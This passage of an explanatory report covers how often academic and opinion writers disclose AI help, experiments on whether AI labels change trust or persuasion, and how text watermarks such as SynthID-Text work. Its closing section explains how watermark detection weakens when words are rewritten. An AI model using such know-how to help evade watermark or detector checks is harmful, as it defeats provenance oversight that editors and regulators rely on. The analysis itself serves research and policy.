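He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the following year. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529 journals. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

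To estimate how much authors used AI, He and Bu counted the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025. Chatbots overuse some adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", so a batch of abstracts that mixes human and AI text should contain them at an intermediate rate:

observed rate = (1 − α) × rate in human text + α × rate in AI text

α is the share of AI text in a batch of papers. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a batch, α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. He and Bu used all the adjectives together and chose the α that made the observed counts most likely. The method estimates α for the whole batch. It can't identify which papers used AI or distinguish polishing from drafting.

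After 2022 the estimated share rose by an average of about 4% a month in journals with a policy and 6% in those without, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.72). This shows that the policies didn't slow AI use, but it is little evidence of whether authors obeyed them, because 96.8% of the journals with a disclosure rule allow AI for writing and editing. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers in the policy group predate the rule.

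He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared AI writing help, or 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but the later figure comes from at most 4,513 papers, and so from about 19 declarations at most. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals in the sample had one, so there is little sign that the rules prompted the declarations, although the comparison is rough because some journals publish many more papers than others.

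He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it in early 2025. The ratio is rough because their method did not identify which individual papers had those signs.

Limited access to full texts probably made the 0.1% too low. Two thirds of the papers the researchers could download came from journals that make more than three quarters of their articles free to read, but such journals published only about 27% of the papers in the full dataset. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a largely random sample of 12,866 engineering papers, including many behind paywalls. Authors declared AI help in 1.1% of papers from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 papers with declarations in 2025. It asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, and 7.0% of its papers had one,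 compared with 1.3% at all other publishers combined.

### What the percentages measure

Two medical publishers counted how often authors declared AI use at submission, because a published paper doesn't show what its authors told the journal privately. The BMJ Group has required authors to answer a question about AI since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 research papers (5.7%) submitted to the group's 49 journals by November 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found declarations in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) submitted to the 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period.

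AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI. But the surveys count anyone who has used AI for any part of their research. Someone who used a chatbot for one of five papers would count as a user but would have only that paper to declare. The gap between use and disclosure is therefore smaller than the difference between these figures, though probably still large.

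The American Association for Cancer Research avoided this problem by running submissions through the detector Pangram. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged 23% of the 11,959 abstracts submitted to the association's ten journals in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release. In the first half of 2025 it flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, but authors declared AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if every manuscript with a declaration was flagged, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts would have had no declaration.

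The overlap is probably smaller in practice, because flags and declarations pick up different kinds of help. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compares the two in economics working papers. About one in eight flagged papers declared AI use, and only about one in seven of those that declared it were flagged. Help with code or data leaves no trace in the prose, and authors may not think light editing needs declaring.

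Computer scientists declare AI help much more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found declarations in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025. Neither conference strictly enforced its policy. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them declare it in the paper or on a submission checklist.

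| Source | Texts counted | Share declaring AI help |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published papers, 2023 to early 2025, mostly open access | 0.1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Manuscripts of all types submitted to JAMA journals, 2023–2025 | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Published engineering papers, 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Research papers submitted to BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 5.7% |
| American Association for Cancer Research | Manuscripts submitted, first half of 2025 | 9% |
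| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

A high declaration rate doesn't guarantee useful declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. According to the statement, AI had only polished the language and had no part in the ideas or analysis. Pangram flagged the statement itself as AI-generated.

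### Opinion pieces and letters in medical journals

The JAMA figures include Viewpoints, the journals' opinion essays, and letters to the editor, which are the closest academic equivalents of op-eds. The odds that authors declared AI use were 1.44 times as high for Viewpoints as for research articles, and 1.63 times as high for letters. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026) reports a later count, extending to October 2025, with ratios of 1.78 for Viewpoints and 1.72 for letters. If 3% of research articles declared AI help, these later ratios would mean that about 5% of Viewpoints and letters did.

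These writers may have used AI more often. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a different detector, Originality.AI, to check 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries and 2.2% of full research articles. Of the 195 flagged articles of all types, six (3.1%) declared AI help in writing. Some flags must be mistakes, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were popular. Still, it flagged commentaries at about three times the rate of research articles, a larger difference than in how often the two groups declared AI help. Opinion writers therefore don't seem to be more candid than researchers, though the two studies covered different articles.

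JAMA's rules may also discourage some authors from answering truthfully. At a panel of journal editors in August 2026, the JAMA editor Yulin Hswen explained that authors may not use AI to draft opinion articles or letters (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Publishing*). An author who declares AI drafting in either admits to breaking the rules. A ban should therefore reduce declarations whether or not authors change how they write.

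### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that the main reason they give for not declaring AI help is fear of being judged. They worry that a single hostile editor or reviewer could get a paper rejected. His company, which edits and translates academic papers, also gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. Some authors evidently hide AI help on purpose, but Staiman gives no figures, and the people he trains aren't a random sample. The researchers He and Bu also suggest fear of stigma as an explanation, and Times Higher Education put it in the headline *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), but He and Bu didn't ask any authors.

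Authors have reason to fear declaring AI help, since people often think less of a writer when they learn that AI helped. Editors' decisions are harder to interpret. Manuscripts rejected by JAMA journals before review were more likely to include a declaration of AI use than those accepted or sent back for revision. But the cancer journals also rejected flagged manuscripts more often before review, and most of those probably carried no declaration, so editors may have been reacting to weak papers rather than to the declaration.

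It is easier to show that the rules are unclear. The editors on the August panel could not agree where routine editing ends and substantive help begins. An audience member who had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges could no longer tell what each had contributed. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require authors to declare AI that "revises" or "edits" a text but not AI that checks its grammar, though one request to a chatbot can do both. The difference between Elsevier and other publishers suggests that authors also need a clear place to make the declaration. But the lack of one can't be the main problem at the BMJ Group, which asked every author about AI use and still got declarations for only 5.7% of papers.

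Some authors don't think they need to declare AI editing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks. Respondents thought editing for readability rarely needed disclosure and drafting parts of a paper sometimes did. Ratings rose by about half a point when the person contributed little. But 96.5% of the ICLR declarations mentioned editing, and 87% of the BMJ authors who declared AI use said it had improved their writing. Many people who edit with AI therefore do declare it, unless some of them used AI for more and admitted only to the most acceptable part.

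Some journals let authors use AI for light editing without declaring it. The publisher Wiley, for example, exempts basic spelling and grammar help. Since detectors can't reliably tell polishing from drafting, an unknown share of the flagged papers without declarations may have broken no rule. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, wants journals to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford), Glynn rejects the idea that authors who don't disclose are merely being cautious and says of not disclosing, "I would describe it as a lie."

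Authors also run little risk by not disclosing AI help. The panel relied on authors' honesty and found no reliable way to catch or punish those who broke the rules. One journal in He and Bu's sample, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, doesn't ask about AI because its staff can't check consistently. Paul Gigot's objection to a disclosure rule for op-eds is similar. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a British business school where 74% of students left a mandatory AI declaration on their coursework blank. After the cancer journals banned AI use by reviewers in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell for one quarter and then started rising again.

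But the ICLR results show that most authors in a field will declare something even without strict enforcement, if a conference gives them a place to do it and their colleagues do the same. Enforcement may matter more for whether the declarations are accurate. Of the four explanations, unclear or poorly placed requests have the best support, because declaration rates vary so much with how publishers ask, though even that evidence compares different fields and publishers. A journal could test the explanations more directly by randomly giving authors either a general question about AI or a list of specific tasks. It could also promise half of each group that reviewers won't see the answers. If more authors declared AI help when given the list, confusion would be part of the problem, and if more did so when given the promise, fear would be part of it.

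### Op-eds and letters to officials

Academics have more reason to declare AI help than most people who write to persuade. Journals ask them about it, editors may follow up, and a false statement could damage their careers. Someone who emails a councillor or posts a manifesto usually faces none of these pressures, so voluntary declarations are likely to be even rarer. None of the 28 flagged op-eds by New York officials included a declaration.

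Some pressures to hide AI use are weaker outside universities. Joan Petrie, the retired nurse who wrote to her local paper, has no promotion to lose if she admits using a chatbot. But she wants readers to oppose the gas ban, so she may leave out anything that makes her letter less convincing. Asking can prompt disclosure, as it did with the nine New York politicians who acknowledged AI use to reporters, though they knew a detector had already flagged their work.

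Opinion pages are the part of advocacy most like journals, since an editor can put a question on the submission form. Judging by the BMJ figures, most writers who use AI would probably not disclose it in answer to a general question. Asking whether any claim, source or reason first came from an AI system would be clearer, but nobody has tested that question. For organised letter campaigns, officials would do better to ask the organiser than each sender, because the organiser knows whether software drafted the letters and senders may not think of a web form as AI.

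Even if a disclosure rule worked fairly well, readers would learn little from a missing label on an op-ed. Suppose 16 of every 100 guest pieces contain AI text, the share Pangram flagged in Semafor's count, and a quarter of those writers declare it, the highest rate the cancer journals' figures allow. Four pieces would carry labels, and 12 of the other 96 would still contain AI text. A missing label would therefore lower the chance that a piece contains AI text only from 16% to 12.5%.

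## Whether disclosure changes what readers believe

When a signer declares AI help or a payment from an interested company, readers may trust the signer less, judge the text to be less accurate or less well argued, or change their opinion less than they would have without the declaration. Studies of disclosure often mix these responses together. A councillor who learns that a chatbot drafted Joan Petrie's letter against the gas ban might think less of Petrie and still vote the way she wants.

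### Funding statements and doctors' judgement

The best-known test of interest disclosure is a randomised study by Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2012. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the researchers asked 269 American internal medicine specialists to each judge three summaries of imaginary trials of made-up drugs. The trials had three levels of rigour, and each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or had no funding statement.

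The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, but the funding statement also affected their judgment. When trials were equally rigorous, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less willing to act on them. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had. These results reflect what the doctors said they would do, since nobody observed them prescribing.

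Discounting company-funded research is reasonable if companies withhold data, leave bad results unpublished or use ghostwriters more often than other funders do, since readers can't see any of this in a summary. But as The Incidental Economist points out, examples of misconduct don't show how much more common it is in company-funded research, so nobody knows how much to discount it.

Other trials found less of an effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a three-arm randomised trial that found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable and relevant whether or not its summary disclosed industry funding. They were more critical when the trial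 reported a positive result. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug representatives or money from drug companies found the trial more credible, so doctors with industry ties may be less inclined to discount the industry's research.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Disclosure can also change what the person disclosing says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Participants guessed what the coins were worth after a brief look, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. Some of the advisers who gained from high guesses had their incentive disclosed.

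Participants discounted the biased advice too little even when they knew about the incentive, and advisers gave more inflated advice when their incentive was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect, and may also feel morally free to do so once they have given fair warning. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in further studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

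Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden incentive suggests $24, and the listener accepts it. After disclosing the incentive, the adviser suggests $28. The listener subtracts $2 and guesses $26, which is further from the truth than the guess made before the disclosure.

An op-ed writer who declares an investment might likewise feel free to argue more one-sidedly. But editors can reject an article and opponents can check its figures, which are restraints the advisers in the experiment didn't face. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and norms reduce the harm. But they argue that the most encouraging laboratory results are unrealistic, because disclosure works best in experiments where the person disclosing is plainly lying. Petrie may sincerely believe every word of her letter, and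 if she declares her consulting fee from the gas company, readers will know which way she might be biased but not by how much.

### What AI labels do to trust in the signer

The main evidence that people lose trust in someone who admits using AI comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. Participants who often used AI themselves also had less trust in people who disclosed using it.

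The same researchers followed this up in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice dismissing a colleague. Those who learned that the managing director had used ChatGPT to draft it gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from those who learned nothing about AI. The lower average falls at about the 32nd percentile of the group that learned nothing about AI. Those who learned about ChatGPT also saw the director's methods as less typical and him as less committed and authentic. If using AI reduces trust partly because it seems unusual, as Schilke and Reimann argue, the effect should shrink as more people use it openly.

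People may object more to AI help with a delicate task like dismissing someone than with an argument about bond yields. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* covers texts closer to advocacy, including a campaign speech and a persuasive comment on a news article. 261 Japanese participants rated the supposed author of each text, learned that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, and rated the author again. The percentages were invented, since GPT-4o had generated all the texts. Participants then generally considered the author less trustworthy, competent, caring and likeable. The ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and less among people who knew more about AI. But because participants had formed an impression before learning about AI, their experience was closer to discovering undisclosed AI help than to reading a label at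 the top of an op-ed.

In some settings a label has little or no effect on readers' impressions. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and found that labelling it as AI-written did not worsen their impressions on average, although readers who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures on news articles and found that detailed ones lowered trust and subscriptions, while a single line left both about the same as no disclosure.

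Detailed statements tell readers more about how a text was written, so this result complicates the case for asking op-ed writers to describe their AI help. However, participants checked an article's sources least often when it disclosed nothing. A disclosure that lowers trust may still be useful if it prompts readers to check a few claims.

### What AI labels do to judgements and opinions

In an experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) measured both perceived accuracy and political opinion among 3,861 adults in Britain, whom a polling company had recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

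The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of its range, and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for basic income fell by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, well within what chance would produce. The label had a similar effect on perceived accuracy whether the article promoted basic income or covered both sides, which suggests that the result might carry over to op-eds.

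Before reading the article, half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI. The estimates imply that the label reduced perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI, so the penalty may be smaller now. They also had no group that read nothing about basic income, so the survey can't show how much the article changed readers' minds. If it barely changed them, a label could not have reduced its persuasive effect by much.

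In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by asking participants for their opinions before and after reading. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message on one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

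The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 more) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

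| Labelled text | Trust in the writer | Perceived accuracy | Opinion on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal notice | Lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Texts shown to Japanese readers | Lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Article on basic income | Not measured | Slightly lower | No significant change |
| Messages on four policies | Not measured | No significant change | No significant change |

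The results of the four experiments are consistent, but none of the experiments measured all three outcomes. We therefore can't be sure that the same readers would distrust a writer and still accept the writer's argument.

The policy messages were also unsigned. Among participants who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a person had. Readers of a signed op-ed probably assume the signer wrote it, so a label would surprise more of them. Gallegos and colleagues also described the AI as an expert, chose little-discussed issues and corrected factual errors in the messages, all of which may have weakened the label's effect. Older participants did react worse to the AI label than to the human one, which could matter to newspapers.

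*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a more recent experiment, suggests that the lack of effect was not due to chance. People talked with a chatbot about a policy, and some were shown a label like the one the European Union has designed for AI content. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants shown the label felt about as warmly towards the chatbot as the others did and no more manipulated by it, although nearly all of them remembered seeing the label.

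Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, however, did reduce its influence. This is encouraging for people who want writers to disclose their interests, because hiding a sponsor largely means hiding an aim. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested chatbots that took the user's side in a personal dispute, and a warning about this tendency changed what people thought of the chatbot without protecting them from its influence.

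### Why an argument can keep its effect

A signed argument gives readers reasons they can weigh for themselves. It also gives them the signer's word that the claims are true and that nothing important is missing. Learning that a chatbot drafted the text mainly weakens the signer's word as evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks the gas ban is equally likely to help or harm the town. Petrie's reasons persuade the reader that harm is three times as likely as benefit, and her word as a nurse multiplies those odds by 1.2. The odds are then 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance of harm. If a label leads the reader to disregard her word, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. The reader may think much less of Petrie, but a three-point difference in belief about the ban is hard to detect in an experiment.

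If Petrie instead gives few reasons and asks readers to trust her reading of three studies, her reasons might multiply the odds by 1.2 and her word by 3. The reader would again end up at 78% without the label, but at only 55% with it. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that relied on evidence and logic, which are closer to the first letter, so their result is much weaker evidence about the second.

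*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. A personal story in a letter works the same way. The memory of struggling to find work that Influent's software attributed to Rachel Antell was evidence of hardship only if it was hers. A label that made officials doubt such stories might therefore change their minds more than a label on a policy argument would.

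People can also rate an argument as weak and still be influenced by it. In one experiment summarised in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), readers judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than a human. These ratings measure readers' opinions of the arguments, not how far the arguments changed their views.

AI text has little persuasive advantage over human text for a label to cancel out. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two and found almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09). Röttger and colleagues found an average advantage of 1.41 points for AI text, which rose to 2.87 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Gallegos and colleagues can't rule out that a label reduces persuasion by up to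 1.73 points, so a label could remove that 1.41-point advantage without the effect showing up in the Gallegos results. Most of the roughly ten points of persuasion would remain, because a similar argument from a person would also have persuaded readers.

This is a problem for supporters of tool disclosure only if they want labels to protect readers from being persuaded. Their better argument is that readers should know how much they can learn about the signer from a text, and labels do affect readers' judgment of that, though crudely. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were trusted less even when they had used AI only for proofreading, so the care worker who had a chatbot translate her objections to bus cuts might lose about as much trust as someone who asked for a whole argument.

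The finding that AI labels hardly change opinions fits the view of Paul Gigot of *The Wall Street Journal* that an argument matters more than the software behind it. The results on trust are harder for him, because readers evidently treat AI use as evidence about the signer's credibility, which is part of his own test. The result from the chatbot that disclosed its aim supports people who care mainly about sponsors, but the trials with doctors are mixed, and the coin experiment suggests that a declaration can make a biased adviser worse.

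### Why honest writers may pay more

An honest signer loses trust by disclosing AI help, while a silent one loses nothing unless somebody finds out. According to Ober, people trust a user least when a third party exposes the AI use, for example with a detector. A signer who thinks only about reputation would therefore stay silent whenever

chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

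Suppose disclosing AI help lowers readers' trust by 18 points, and being exposed for hiding it lowers trust by 30. Writers who stay silent then lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. Stanley Druckenmiller might have expected a higher chance than that, because many people read his column and some of them have AI detectors. The chance is probably far lower for someone who writes to a councillor.

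Making disclosure compulsory wouldn't remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. If everyone obeyed a disclosure rule, writers would at least no longer benefit from staying silent, but if few obey, the rule makes matters worse by exposing only the most honest writers to the penalty. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can encourage concealment and punish those who comply, even when their work is equally good. Researchers who hide AI help because they fear being judged may be right about how readers would react.

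If labels reduce trust but not persuasion, they would hurt a nurse who cares what her neighbours think of her more than a campaign that wants votes and has no reputation to protect. The campaign could label every letter and lose very little. But campaigns may not know this, or may fear that officials will discard labelled letters unread. They would then hide AI help, even though present evidence about policy arguments suggests that hiding it has only a small benefit.

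An opinion page could reduce the penalty for disclosure by asking every contributor whether AI supplied a claim, source or reason, and printing every answer, including "no". Readers might still trust someone like the care worker less, since reassuring wording didn't prevent the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. But those experiments didn't test a page where everyone had to answer.

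### Testing the tool and the sponsor together

Settling the dispute between Gigot's critics and people who care mainly about sponsors would take an experiment that varies both disclosures. Researchers could give four randomly assigned groups the same op-ed by Petrie, telling one that a chatbot drafted it, another that the gas company pays her, a third both, and the fourth neither. They would ask readers about the ban before and after, and also how much they trusted her and how accurate they found the op-ed. A fifth group would read something unrelated, so the researchers could measure how much the op-ed itself changed opinions.

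None of the experiments described here did this, and it isn't clear whether anyone has. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* comes closest because it tested an AI label and a disclosure of persuasive intent, but it used a chatbot rather than a signed text with a paying sponsor.

The experiment would need about 8,000 people in its four main groups, or 2,000 per note, to detect a difference of 1.5 points, about the advantage Röttger's team found for AI text. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and halving the difference quadruples the number required.

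Half the readers should see a version in which Petrie explains what the three studies measured, and the other half should see one in which she says only that she has read them. If the chatbot note changed opinions only in the second version, editors would have a reason to require the note when a writer relies on her own expertise, and much less reason when she sets out evidence that readers can check. If the note about the gas company changed opinions in both versions and the chatbot note in neither, Gigot's critics would do better to ask him about Druckenmiller's bonds. The responses of readers who saw both notes would show whether the chatbot note distracts people from the one about the money.

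## Whether watermarks, records and detectors can reveal AI help

If most writers don't declare AI help, one response is for AI companies to build evidence of it into their tools, so that an editor or official can check a text without asking the signer. Such a check wouldn't depend on the signer's honesty or memory, and it could work even when five people in a senator's office had edited the same op-ed. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) similarly argues that academic journals can enforce a disclosure rule only if they can detect AI text accurately.

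The European Commission (2026) set five requirements in a study of ways to mark and identify AI text. A method should tell AI text from human text, survive editing, work consistently while being hard to forge, be easy for outsiders to use, and ideally let one check cover every company's models. Readers of advocacy would also want the method to show whether AI supplied the argument or only the wording.

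### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

A watermark is a statistical pattern in an AI system's choice of words that a matching program can detect. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number usually determines which one comes next. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Few readers would care which word the model picked, and a watermark uses many such choices.

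Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that favours certain words:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software converts the previous token into a number by a fixed rule.
2. That number starts a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The same previous token always produces the same split.
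3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured token, which makes the model more likely to choose one.
4. The model picks a token, and the process starts again with a new split.

Anyone who knows the rule can repeat the splits for a finished text and count the favoured tokens, without having access to the model. Someone who writes without AI will use favoured tokens only as often as chance allows. The test compares the count with chance:

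z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. Chance alone would produce about γT favoured tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to about three in 100,000 human-written texts.

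Suppose Joan Petrie, the retired nurse who opposes a ban on gas connections, sends a letter of 200 words. Assume that each word is one token and γ is 0.25. The expected number of favoured words by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If an AI system wrote the whole letter and 90 of its words (45%) are favoured, z is about 6.5, well above the threshold.

Polishing is hard to detect even when nobody tries to hide it. Suppose Petrie wrote the letter and the system replaced 40 of her 200 words. At the same 45% rate, 18 of the replacements should be favoured, along with 40 of her remaining 160 words by chance. The expected total of 58 gives a z of about 1.3, and roughly one in ten letters written without any AI would score that high. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would still catch only about 15% of letters polished this much, and it would wrongly flag 1% of human letters.

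Longer texts are easier to test because the extra favoured words add up faster than the random variation. At the rates in this example, a text written entirely by AI reaches an average z of 4 at 75 words. If AI chose a fifth of the words, the text would need nearly 1,900 words to reach the same average, which is longer than most op-eds.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 AI-written passages of 200 tokens each, favouring half the vocabulary at each step, and detected 98.4% of them. Most of the passages they missed had predictable wording, often because the model was reproducing memorised text. After "Barack", for example, the model will produce "Obama" whether or not the software favours it. A letter that mostly quotes a by-law would likewise carry little of the watermark.

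Google's SynthID-Text replaces the list of favoured words with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random number. It then draws eight candidates for the next token using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. Each candidate gets a random score of 0 or 1, and the higher score in each pair wins, with ties decided at random. The four winners compete under a second set of scores and the last two under a third, and the final winner becomes the next token.

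To test a text, a program with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. Unmarked text should get about half the possible points, and marked text somewhat more. More rounds give more evidence per word, but each extra round adds less than the one before. The researchers generally used 30.

The tournament's main advantage is that it can mark text without lowering the quality of the writing. A bonus for favoured words makes the model choose some words more often than it otherwise would. A tournament with two candidates per match avoids this because its scores are unrelated to meaning. "Grey" wins in some places and "overcast" in others, so over many texts each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers in an experiment covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference.

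The technology blogger John Gruber argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that a writing tool must not sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed clues about a text's origin. No experiment can show that the loss is exactly zero, and Dathathri and colleagues concede that their usual setting makes a model's answers to the same request slightly less varied. But if 20 million responses revealed no difference in quality, any loss of clarity or quality in a single letter must be very small.

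### Which companies mark text and who can check

Three large AI companies had begun to watermark text by late 2026, partly to meet the European Union's marking rules. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and describes its current coverage in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The information on Google comes from staff replies in a developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, where an employee first denied that Google marked text sent through its developer interface and later corrected this. OpenAI calls its system textGrain, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

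| Company | Text it marks | Who can check text for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, including regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers |
| Google | Gemini output, including through the developer interface | Nobody outside Google has a public tool |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere, output for developers who opt in | Researchers first |

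A newspaper that received Petrie's letter could apply to use Anthropic's detector, but a neighbour who read the letter in print could not. The newspaper would also have to ask each company separately, because every company has its own key and Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Using more detectors also raises the chance of wrongly flagging a human letter. If each of five companies' detectors wrongly flagged 1% of human letters, and their errors were unrelated, an editor who used all five would wrongly flag almost 5%.

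Short letters may carry no mark. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many messages to a councillor are shorter than that.

Rewriting weakens a watermark too. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its detector. At a setting meant to flag 1% of human-written passages, the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. A press office and a newspaper's editors can easily change that much of an op-ed, even if nobody wants to conceal anything.

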